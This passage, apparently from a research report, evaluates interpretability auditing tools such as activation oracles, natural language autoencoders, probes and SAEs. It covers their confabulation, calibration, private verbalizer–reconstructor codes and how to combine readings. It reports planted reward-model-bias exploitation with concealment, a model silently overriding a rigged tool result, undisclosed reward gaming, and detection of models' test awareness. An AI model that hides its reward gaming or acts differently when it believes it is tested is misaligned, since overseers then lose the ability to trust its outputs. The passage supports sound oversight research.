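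Torrielli and colleagues also varied how strongly the method injects the activations. They took the oracle's most probable answer at five strengths, from half to one and a half times the usual value, and used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence. This separated right from wrong answers fairly well on three oracles, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.76, but was no better than chance on Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary resampling at T = 1.0 did better on all four. The ECE was at least 0.40 on every oracle, partly because five answers allow only five possible confidence values.

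### When the oracle repeats a mistake

In 44% to 64% of Torrielli and colleagues' samples, none of the twenty answers named the secret, so the reading is wrong whatever its agreement rate. If 14 of the 20 answers in such a sample are "password", the agreement rate of 0.70 estimates how often the oracle would write "password" again, but nothing in the answers shows that the probability of "password" being right is zero.

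The oracle may also have information about the secret even if none of its twenty answers contains it. If an oracle writes the right word with probability q, the chance that the word is missing from all twenty answers is (1 − q)²⁰. This is 36% for q = 0.05 and 5% for q = 0.14. Forced choice can detect probabilities this small if the auditor has a list of candidates.

In another 11% to 22% of samples, depending on the oracle, at least one answer named the secret but a different answer was the most common. These figures are the share of samples in which the secret appeared minus the share in which the most common answer was correct. An auditor who can test several hypotheses should therefore look at less common answers too, especially when the most common one is a generic word like "secret".

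Torrielli and colleagues found that the agreement rate is usually lower for words copied from the question or the prompt than for right answers, which is one reason agreement separates right from wrong answers fairly well on this task. But this depends on the oracle being inconsistent when it is wrong. In the arithmetic test in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle kept giving "10" and "12" whatever the problem. On such a task, agreement would be high but unrelated to accuracy.

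An auditor can detect a default answer by asking the same question about unrelated activations. Jo did this with activations from prompts about philosophy, recipes and other topics. When asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive", the oracle chose "drive" in 19 of 23 readings, so a reading of "drive" is weak evidence about the model even if every repetition agrees. A reading of "walk" is more informative, because the oracle chose it in 4 of the 23 unrelated readings but in 15 of 22 taken just before the model gave its recommendation. Part of that difference may come from the topic, since the unrelated prompts didn't mention walking or driving.

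For a hidden word, the equivalent check uses models with other secrets. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often the explanations for each model mention the other models' secrets. These false mentions are rare for most words, but "book" and "song" turn up for many models. Suppose "book" appears in 14 of 20 explanations for the model under audit and in 12 of 20 for models with other secrets. Most of the 14 mentions then reflect the decoder's general tendency to produce "book", so they are weak evidence that it is the hidden word.

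Such checks can expose a word that the decoder outputs too often, but they are less useful for finding a word it has learned to avoid. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trained oracles on activations from models that were each hiding a word, and this made the oracles worse at finding their own model's hidden word. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. A linear probe could still detect the word inside the last group of oracles when they failed to write it, so the word was lost between the activation and the answer. Resampling such an oracle would probably produce other words repeatedly, and an auditor would have a better chance of finding the hidden word with an oracle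 trained on a different model.

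## Checking individual claims in a long decoder explanation

An agreement rate suits a one-word answer, but an NLA's explanation often contains a dozen claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a text about Korean historical records, the explanation got the theme right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text doesn't mention. A single confidence score for the whole explanation would be too low for the theme or too high for the source, so an auditor has to assess each claim separately.

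### Themes, repeated claims and deleted claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims about the input text from each explanation and mark them as true or false. About 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person, place or work and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. These rates are approximate because the model sometimes misclassified claims.

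The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's explanation appeared in the explanations of the nine earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Suppose, using made-up rates, that 40% of true details but only 10% of false ones recur at five or more of the earlier tokens. A detail that starts with a 24% chance of being true has odds of 0.24/0.76 = 0.32. Recurrence multiplies the odds by 4, which gives 1.26, or a probability of 56%. An auditor can measure the two rates for a particular NLA by checking a sample of its claims against the text.

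This check assumes that the NLA doesn't make the same mistake at every token. Some mistakes will recur, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer reads them all. Comparing a claim with other possible claims can help rule out a recurring mistake. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and the explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it. Across five such transcripts, the explanations almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't naming foreign languages at random. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

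A claim that doesn't recur can still be true. In another test, the researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave this answer, which the researchers interpreted as the model noticing the mismatch, not planning to deceive. The lack of repetition is evidence about when the thought occurred, if it did.

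A third check uses the reconstructor, the half of the NLA that rebuilds the activation from the text. The researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences hold on average but are noisy for individual texts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on a single claim. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the rise in error depends on how close the deleted claim is to the text's content, and that true claims raise it more only because they are usually the closest.

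### Confabulation rates and the effect of training

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text the target model had read. The judge had to quote the relevant passage whenever it marked a claim as supported or contradicted. The researchers excluded predictions about later text and claims about the target model's hidden computation.

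| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in those claims | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The last two columns show how much a reader can learn from the same explanations. A judge that saw only the explanation answered multiple-choice questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates.

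An explanation can be mostly false and still be useful for telling what a text is about. One source text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation gives three different real names, all wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text is about somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues also used a harder test, with questions that two similar texts answer differently. For example, if one text says Alice lent Bob a book and the other says Bob lent it to Alice, the question might be who lent the book. In NLAs they trained themselves, an explanation of the right text raised the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.31 to 0.49 compared with no explanation. With two options, that is a rise from 50% to roughly 68–82%. An explanation of the wrong text lowered the log-probability by 0.91 to 1.86, so a reader who relies on a wrong detail can end up worse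 off than one with no explanation.

The evidence is mixed on whether training increases confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open-weight models with the same recipe and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Their confabulation index correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96 over training. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, and half of the index measures writing defects, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found to increase. The share of claims or tokens that were unsupported rose by at most 11 percentage points.

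The difference may come from the target models, since Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, while Anthropic's result is for Claude models. The two teams also used different judges. But neither found that training reduced false claims, which is surprising if deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones.

### Changing one claim at a time

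Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on specific claims. For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, a language model changed one claim in an explanation to a false alternative and left the rest alone. Dingeto then compared the reconstructions using the score

r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and the real activation, and c₀ is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original explanations averaged 0.84. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers r by more than a threshold.

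Only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05 (95% interval 1.5% to 2.9%), compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These are lower bounds because the reconstruction score isn't very sensitive. In a control test, a similar method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test on specific claims missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share at 0.05 would be about 7 or 8%. Many of the details are probably missing from the activation, since a linear probe recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time after correcting for chance.

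The test needs edits that change exactly one claim. One language model did this in only 68% of its edits, and its larger rewrites made claims look about seven times as grounded as they were. The model that Dingeto used for the results above made valid edits 99% of the time. Another method, which takes less compute, replaces the words of a claim with neutral filler and measures the drop in r. Its results agreed almost perfectly with those of the edit-based test.

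Paraphrasing the explanations kept 89% of the score, while masking all their content words left only 4%, so the score depends mainly on the general content.

Even a grounded claim can be false. Dingeto trained small models on template stories, so the correct name, place and object were always known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing "market" lowered r by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while changing the correct name lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which the false words carried information. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

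Dingeto exposed the codes by using a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. In the parts of the story where a code had developed, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. An auditor who relies on deletion or edit tests should therefore repeat them with an independently trained reconstructor. Released NLAs may not have this problem. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2% as far as switching to the explanation of a different conversation did.

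### True accounts against near-identical rivals

An auditor often has to choose between two accounts of the same activation. Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could make this choice by turning each account into an activation and checking which was closer to the real one. A person reading the explanation can't make this comparison, so the test should favour the NLA.

The NLA's own explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with a single changed claim only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73% over 35 conversations. This result is compatible with either guessing or a modest ability to detect false claims. Swapping words without deliberately changing a claim gave results closer to 50%.

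In one example, the explanation makes nine claims, including that the user is asking about trademark compliance. A rival version changes "trademark" to "copyright". On average, such changes increase the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by only 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that keep every claim true increase it by 1.78 degrees, so the false version would usually give a closer reconstruction than a true paraphrase.

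The effect of a false word is so small partly because of geometry. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so the new error is about

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The test could make the reconstructor look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. Lek and colleagues found that the text didn't support most claims from the released NLA for this model. If the user wasn't asking about trademarks, the test compares two false claims and has no right answer. For the same reason, Dingeto's edits must often have replaced one false detail with another. A better test would use only claims already checked against the text.

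### Why a good reconstruction score doesn't certify a claim

NLA training compares each reconstruction with one real activation. The reconstructor is never trained to choose between a true and a false account, so a false claim lowers the reward only if it moves the reconstruction further from the activation.

Many false claims don't make the reconstruction worse. Under squared error, the best reconstruction for a given text is the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer would write that text. Suppose the verbalizer can detect that a passage gives someone's real name, but not which name, so it picks one at random. Explanations with "Kristopher" and "Tracy" then come from the same mixture of activations and have the same best reconstruction, so the verbalizer gets the same reward whichever name it writes.

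The verbalizer could also leave the name out, but its early training probably discourages this. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it to reproduce summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text. The verbalizer receives only an activation, so it learns to write details that often can't be recovered from that activation. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps its writing close to this style.

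Some false claims improve the reconstruction. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still moves the reconstruction towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations to remove contradictions, FVE fell substantially. The contradictory claims can't all have been true, but some of them evidently carried information that the reconstructor used.

Claims about what the model is doing are even harder to verify. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of an explanation that first describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be false without affecting the score. Anthropic's deletion test doesn't resolve this problem because it covered only claims about the input text.

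Some evidence suggests that such claims can matter. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and used this edit to steer the model, as they had with the carrot couplet. This made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. The wording therefore corresponds to something that affects the model's choice, but that something could be a representation of the instructions rather than a belief about being graded.

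The examples used at the start of training also affect how many claims are true. Denamganaï describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that changed only these examples. With normal examples, a judge rated 7.6% of the claims as plausible after reinforcement learning, down from 21% before it. With deliberately implausible examples, the final figure was 0.7%. The two NLAs had nearly the same FVE (0.70 and 0.68), so an auditor comparing them by FVE would barely notice that one made about ten times as many plausible claims.

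### NLAs that make fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues propose a different training objective, Flow-NLA. Standard training rewards an explanation for helping to predict the average of the activations it could describe, so it can miss useful information that leaves this average unchanged. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, and any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of right and left is also zero, so the expected error is still 2 and the explanation earns no extra reward.

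Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify the original as "right". The reward adds up how well the reconstructor predicts the noise over many noise levels, because with very little noise the copy already reveals the original, and with pure noise the method has the same blind spot as before.

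The table compares standard and Flow-NLA training on the same models, with writing defects counted per explanation.

| Target model | Unsupported claims: standard, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text: standard, Flow-NLA | Writing defects: standard, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7%, 71.9% | 79.7%, 80.3% | 1.63, 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8%, 60.8% | 84.2%, 83.8% | 1.38, 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3%, 72.8% | 77.5%, 78.4% | 1.50, 0.75 |

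Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models, with little change in how well readers could answer questions, but most claims were still unsupported. Part of the difference may be due to chance or other training choices, since the released Qwen NLA and the researchers' own standard version differ by 9 points, about as much as the two methods differ on Apertus. The argument about directions explains why the new objective should reward more information, but not why it should reduce confabulation, because the objective doesn't compare claims with the text.

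Bazzani and Mossing used extra training to reduce false claims. They trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations, then added 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four possible continuations and scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added to Qwen3-8B's activations. Claude Opus 4.8 also graded the final test, so some of the improvement may be specific to its way of grading.

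Using the accuracy reward throughout training made the explanations vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the baseline NLA placed the event at the wrong universities. The NLA trained with the reward throughout called it an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is safer but much less informative. Using the reward for a shorter phase raised the vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

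Lek and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy against the text could bias explanations away from what the activation contains. The accuracy score doesn't measure this bias. The judge in Bazzani and Mossing's training ignores claims about the model's inner state because it can't check them, so better accuracy on the text doesn't show that those claims have improved.

Selecting the best explanation after training helps less. When Dingeto had a judge choose the most truthful of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

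### Checking a claim with a separate probe

An auditor can use a probe to check a claim without the NLA's reconstructor. If an explanation mentions a compass, the auditor can train a probe on labelled activations to detect compasses, then test whether it detects one in the activation being explained. The auditor needs labels for the property, and the activation has to contain the property in a form that the probe can read.

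Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, by checking claims that particular words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Dingeto then trained another copy of the model with an extra loss that kept 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. On this copy, a new probe reached an AUROC of 0.96. The benefit did not extend to other words, for which the AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.70 on the ordinary model.

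These results don't show how well probes would check the claims of the released NLAs, whose target models had no such training. In Dingeto's template stories, a probe on a normally trained model flagged 27 claims, all of them false, but missed the other 706 false claims about details that came before the activation. It was rarely confident enough to contradict a claim, so an auditor shouldn't treat the lack of a contradiction as confirmation.

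When a probe can detect the property, it is much harder to fool than the reconstruction score. Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones chosen to keep that score high. These replacements lowered the score about 87% less than random false words did. The probe still separated true from false words with an AUC of 0.95 on the specially trained model, but it performed at chance on the ordinary one. The auditor has to recheck the probe if the target model is trained further.

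### Checking the carrot explanation step by step

The NLA explanation from the start of the report shows how these checks work together. Its prompt was "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break.

1. Split the explanation into claims and sort them by what could settle them. Its claims about the text include that it is playful verse, that it is a limerick, that it has the header "Foolish poetry!", that someone asks for help with rhymes, and that the last word before the line break is "rabbit". It also predicts that the next line will end on "rabbit". A reader might conclude that the model is planning this rhyme, which is a claim about its processing.

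2. Check the claims about the text against the prompt. The text is verse, but it is a couplet, not a limerick. The header and the request for help don't exist, and the last word is "it". The false claim about "rabbit" is worth keeping for the next step, because the NLA may have mistaken a word that the model expects to write for one that it has read.

3. Compare the prediction with several continuations sampled from the target model. The model does end the line with "rabbit", so the prediction is right. But a language model could guess this from "carrot" and "grab it". To see how much the NLA adds, the auditor can ask another model to predict the ending from the prompt alone.

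4. Generate more explanations for the same token and its neighbours. "Rabbit" appears in all five paragraphs of the original explanation, while the header appears in one. This is weaker evidence than repetition across separate explanations, because the verbalizer sees its earlier paragraphs when writing the later ones. The auditor should also check explanations of unrelated poems to see whether the NLA often mentions rabbits. If the word is missing at neighbouring tokens, the claim can still be true, since the model may represent the rhyme mainly at the line break.

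5. Use deletion or edits to decide which remaining claims to investigate first, not which to accept. If changing "rabbit" to "mouse" barely affects the reconstruction, this says little, because the reconstructor often ignores single words. If the effect is large, a second reconstructor can help to rule out a private code. A probe for the planned rhyme would be stronger evidence, but it would need many labelled couplets.

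6. Intervene on the model to test the claim about its processing. Anthropic's steering from "rabbit" to "mouse" did this. It gives an auditor better evidence that the activation carries information that influences the rhyme than that the model is planning ahead.

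## Comparing and combining the three readings on one question

An auditor can run a probe, a sparse autoencoder and a decoder on the same transcript. Agreement between them is weaker evidence if all three could be wrong for the same reason. The table shows what each returns when the auditor asks whether a model treats a task as a test.

| Method | What it returns | Labels it needs before its confidence means anything | What a wrong reading can look like |
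|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score, such as 0.9 | Cases where the model did and did not believe it was in a test, some for training and others for calibration | 0.9 on an ordinary question laid out like an exam |
| SAE feature named "evaluation" | A strength, such as 7 | None for training, but labelled texts in each range of activation | 7 on a list of lettered options |
| Activation oracle | "Evaluation" or "deployment", with a score for each | Cases with known answers, for each wording of the question | "Evaluation" for almost any activation |
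| NLA | Paragraphs that may mention a test | Cases with known beliefs, plus a check on whoever decides what counts as a mention | A mention of tests because the user is designing one |

Nobody can observe the model's belief, so researchers often label cases by the type of prompt instead, which can change the question being asked. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell test prompts from deployment prompts and then reworded the prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, but one model, Gemma-2-9B, became less accurate at answering the same question, dropping from 58% to 34%. The probe still identified the type of prompt but no longer showed what the model would conclude.

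An SAE feature may measure something different from the other readings, and when two readings disagree, both may be right about different things. In a small exploratory test on Gemma-3-1B, Nayan and colleagues found no feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction. Most of the features that differed strongly between the two types of prompt responded to formatting. They also compared six measures of test awareness across their 37 models, and only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a significant correlation. With only 37 models, a correlation below about 0.33 would not be significant, so weaker links may exist.

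### Three methods on the same prompts

Donnelly and colleagues compared ten probes, an activation oracle and the Jacobian Lens on the model they had trained to write "§" when it believes it is being tested. They did not test an SAE. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, by replacing the later layers with their average linear effect. They scored the lens by how much probability it gave to words about evaluation compared with words about deployment.

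The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting the sign from the activation just before the model starts reasoning. It uses the version of each method with the best median.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real conversations | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH: reasoning problems | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench: harmful requests with added hints of a test | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
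| Triggers: harmful tasks with placeholders that suggest a test | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The BBH row provides almost no evidence, because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", is enough to predict the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. No method works on all three of the other sets. The probe does well on real conversations but no better than chance on EvalAwareBench, where the oracle does best. An auditor would need to know which set the transcripts resembled to decide which method to trust.

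The medians are also inflated, since each comes from the best of several versions. The choice of version mattered more than the choice of method. For example, the lens had a median of 0.531 with a word list published by Anthropic and 0.717 with the best list.

One of the losing probes shows that a direction can influence a belief without detecting it well, so a successful steering experiment doesn't validate the direction as a probe. The probe's direction is the average difference between 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Its AUROC on WildChat was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. But when Donnelly and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations at several layers, the share of WildChat answers with the sign rose from 15% to 38%. Subtracting it cut the share to 1%.

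### Audits with an SAE, an NLA or neither

Another way to judge a method is by whether it helps someone finish an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared methods this way on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

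The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It won if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just listing odd behaviours. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could not search the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools.

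The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects the behaviours. Both tools learned from generic text that didn't mention the invented paper. However, the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the paper, while the SAE did not start with this information. When an NLA explanation names the Oxford study, the name may therefore come partly from the NLA's weights. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the explanation weaker evidence about the activation. Running the same NLA on activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions the study without a cue from the activation.

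The advantage was also narrow. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the underlying idea. When agents could search the early training data, they often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours. Its investigating agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and return its replies. Some tools that performed well when tested alone did not help the agent, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a better audit.

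### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for these tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on unplanted behaviours, using a pipeline called CHIVE. An agent looks for surprising answers, edits the prompt, and samples the model again to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

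Each such experiment tests the claim that a given edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A language model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either without tools or with up to five calls to one of the tools. The table gives the AUROC of these estimates on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

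| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. Opus did use the NLA's output, changing its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four-fifths of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The NLA made Opus more sceptical of claims in general without making it better at distinguishing true ones from false ones.

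In one case, plausible explanations misled Opus. A user asked about the goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus concluded that the default setting didn't matter. It lowered its probability for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

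Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do better on planted behaviours because a planted secret shows up in the activations as something absent from the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools rarely connect it to the behaviour. Only 3 of 479 true claims had an NLA explanation that stated the causal link. Bazzani and Mossing say that activations may contain little information about what the model would do under a different prompt. Their improved NLAs were no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

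The result is less discouraging for hidden beliefs. The tools have little to add in this test because the transcript alone supports a good prediction. A transcript may reveal much less about a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, so the tools could add more there, but there is no experiment to provide the correct answer for checking them.

### Combining readings that share errors

Suppose a probe and an oracle both indicate that a model thinks it is being tested. The usual way to combine them starts from each reading's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the reading occurs when the property is present than when it is absent. Then

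odds after both readings = prior odds × (probe's ratio) × (oracle's ratio)

With a prior of 1% and two likelihood ratios of 10, the odds go from 1/99 to 100/99, a probability of about 50%. This is correct only if the two methods err independently, both when the property is present and when it is absent. If the oracle merely repeats the probe's result, its ratio should be 1, and the odds are then 10/99, a probability of about 9%.

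Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 come from a model that believes it is being tested. Each method flags 80 of these 100 and 792 of the other 9,900, which is 80% against 8% and so a ratio of 10. The probability after two flags depends on how the errors overlap:

| Oracle's behaviour on transcripts the probe flagged | Flagged by both, property present | Flagged by both, property absent | Probability that the property is present |
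|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of the correct alarms and 8% of the false ones (independent) | 64 | 63 | 50% |
| Flags 90% of the correct alarms and 50% of the false ones | 72 | 396 | 15% |
| Flags all of them (a repeat) | 80 | 792 | 9% |

In the middle row, the ratio to multiply by is the oracle's ratio among transcripts the probe has flagged, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Estimating it requires labelled cases on which both methods have been run. A thousand cases without the property would include about 80 false alarms from the probe, enough to measure the oracle's 50% false-alarm rate on them to within about 11 percentage points. The auditor also needs cases with the property, which are usually harder to find.

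CHIVE gives an example of overlapping evidence. In a subset of the Gemma claims, a judge found at least one supporting clue in the NLA's explanations for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a ratio of about 1.6. Multiplying the transcript-based odds by 1.6 would count much of the same evidence twice. When Karvonen and colleagues added the clues to a prediction from the transcript alone, the AUROC rose by only 0.001.

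For continuous scores, the auditor can fit a logistic regression to both scores at once, which allows for the overlap between them. The possible gain is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose both scores follow bell curves of equal width, each separates the two classes by d standard deviations, and their correlation within each class is ρ. The best combination has a separation of

d · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

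If each score has an AUROC of 0.80 alone, the combination reaches 0.88 when ρ = 0, 0.83 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.81 when ρ = 0.8. However, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) reports that the average correlation between real monitors barely predicts the gain from combining them, so the auditor should measure the combination's performance directly.

Readings of one activation can be wrong together for several reasons. If the activation represents exam format strongly and suspicion weakly, a probe, a feature and an NLA may all indicate a test. Two probes trained on the same mislabelled prompts will share the resulting errors. A text monitor is more likely to make different errors, which may be why adding activations to text improved detection in Gao's audit.

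The same caution applies when SAE features agree with an NLA's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that features generally supported the explanations, even though many specific claims in them were false. This can happen because features tend to capture broad concepts. A feature for Korean history supports the explanation's theme, but it would be active whether the explanation named the right chronicle or the wrong one, so its likelihood ratio for the name is about 1 and the name remains as doubtful as before.

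### A wrong tool result that the model ignored

A different kind of evidence is more useful than another reading of the same activation. In the rigged code tool case, the NLA's explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out the correct answer, 491, before calling the tool and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's 492.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each active SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. The model's final answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the earlier result. The graph is not fully independent of the NLA, since both start from activations and the feature names are hypotheses. But it traces influence from one token to another, which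 a description of a single activation cannot do.

The graph supports an account of where 491 came from, but not of why the model failed to mention the discrepancy, so it can't rule out concealment.

The NLA supported an explanation that an auditor would probably have considered anyway. When Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without giving the cause and asked for five possible explanations, both models put this one first in all ten attempts. A further test would be to give the audited model problems too hard to solve without the tool. If the explanation is right, the model should report the tool's number even when that number is wrong.

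## How people judge a fluent explanation and a numeric score

A person reads a probe's score of 0.9 or a decoder's paragraph and decides whether to act on it. They may trust one more than the other, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

No published experiment seems to show people text from an NLA or an activation oracle beside a probe score or a feature activation and measure which they trust more. The closest experiments measure whether people can use one kind of output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gave three annotators an explanation of an SAE feature and two texts, only one of which activated the feature. On average, the annotators picked the right text for 31.67 of 50 features with explanations from activation oracles and 43.67 with explanations from the paper's own method, where guessing would give 25. This measures how informative the explanations are, not how much the annotators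 trusted them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) shows users a live display of what a chatbot internally represents about them, and reports that the display changed their attitudes to AI. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) includes a small audit with SAE features, but uses a language model in place of the human reader.

The evidence below therefore comes from related tasks, where people judge an AI's answer with or without an explanation. They can often check part of the explanation against a photograph, a text or their own knowledge, but nobody can check a decoder's text against the raw activation this way. The effects could therefore be larger or smaller for decoders.

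### Stated trust

People say they trust a model's prediction more when a chart explaining it comes with text. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explain a model's behaviour, such as a heatmap marking the suspected fault on a circuit board. Each person rated the charts once without text and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. When the text was included, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

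The experiment didn't test whether participants understood the model correctly or would accept a wrong prediction, so we can't tell if the model deserved the extra trust. Some of the text also added information that wasn't in the chart. The circuit board explanation included a result from an earlier study, in which heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system however well the text is written.

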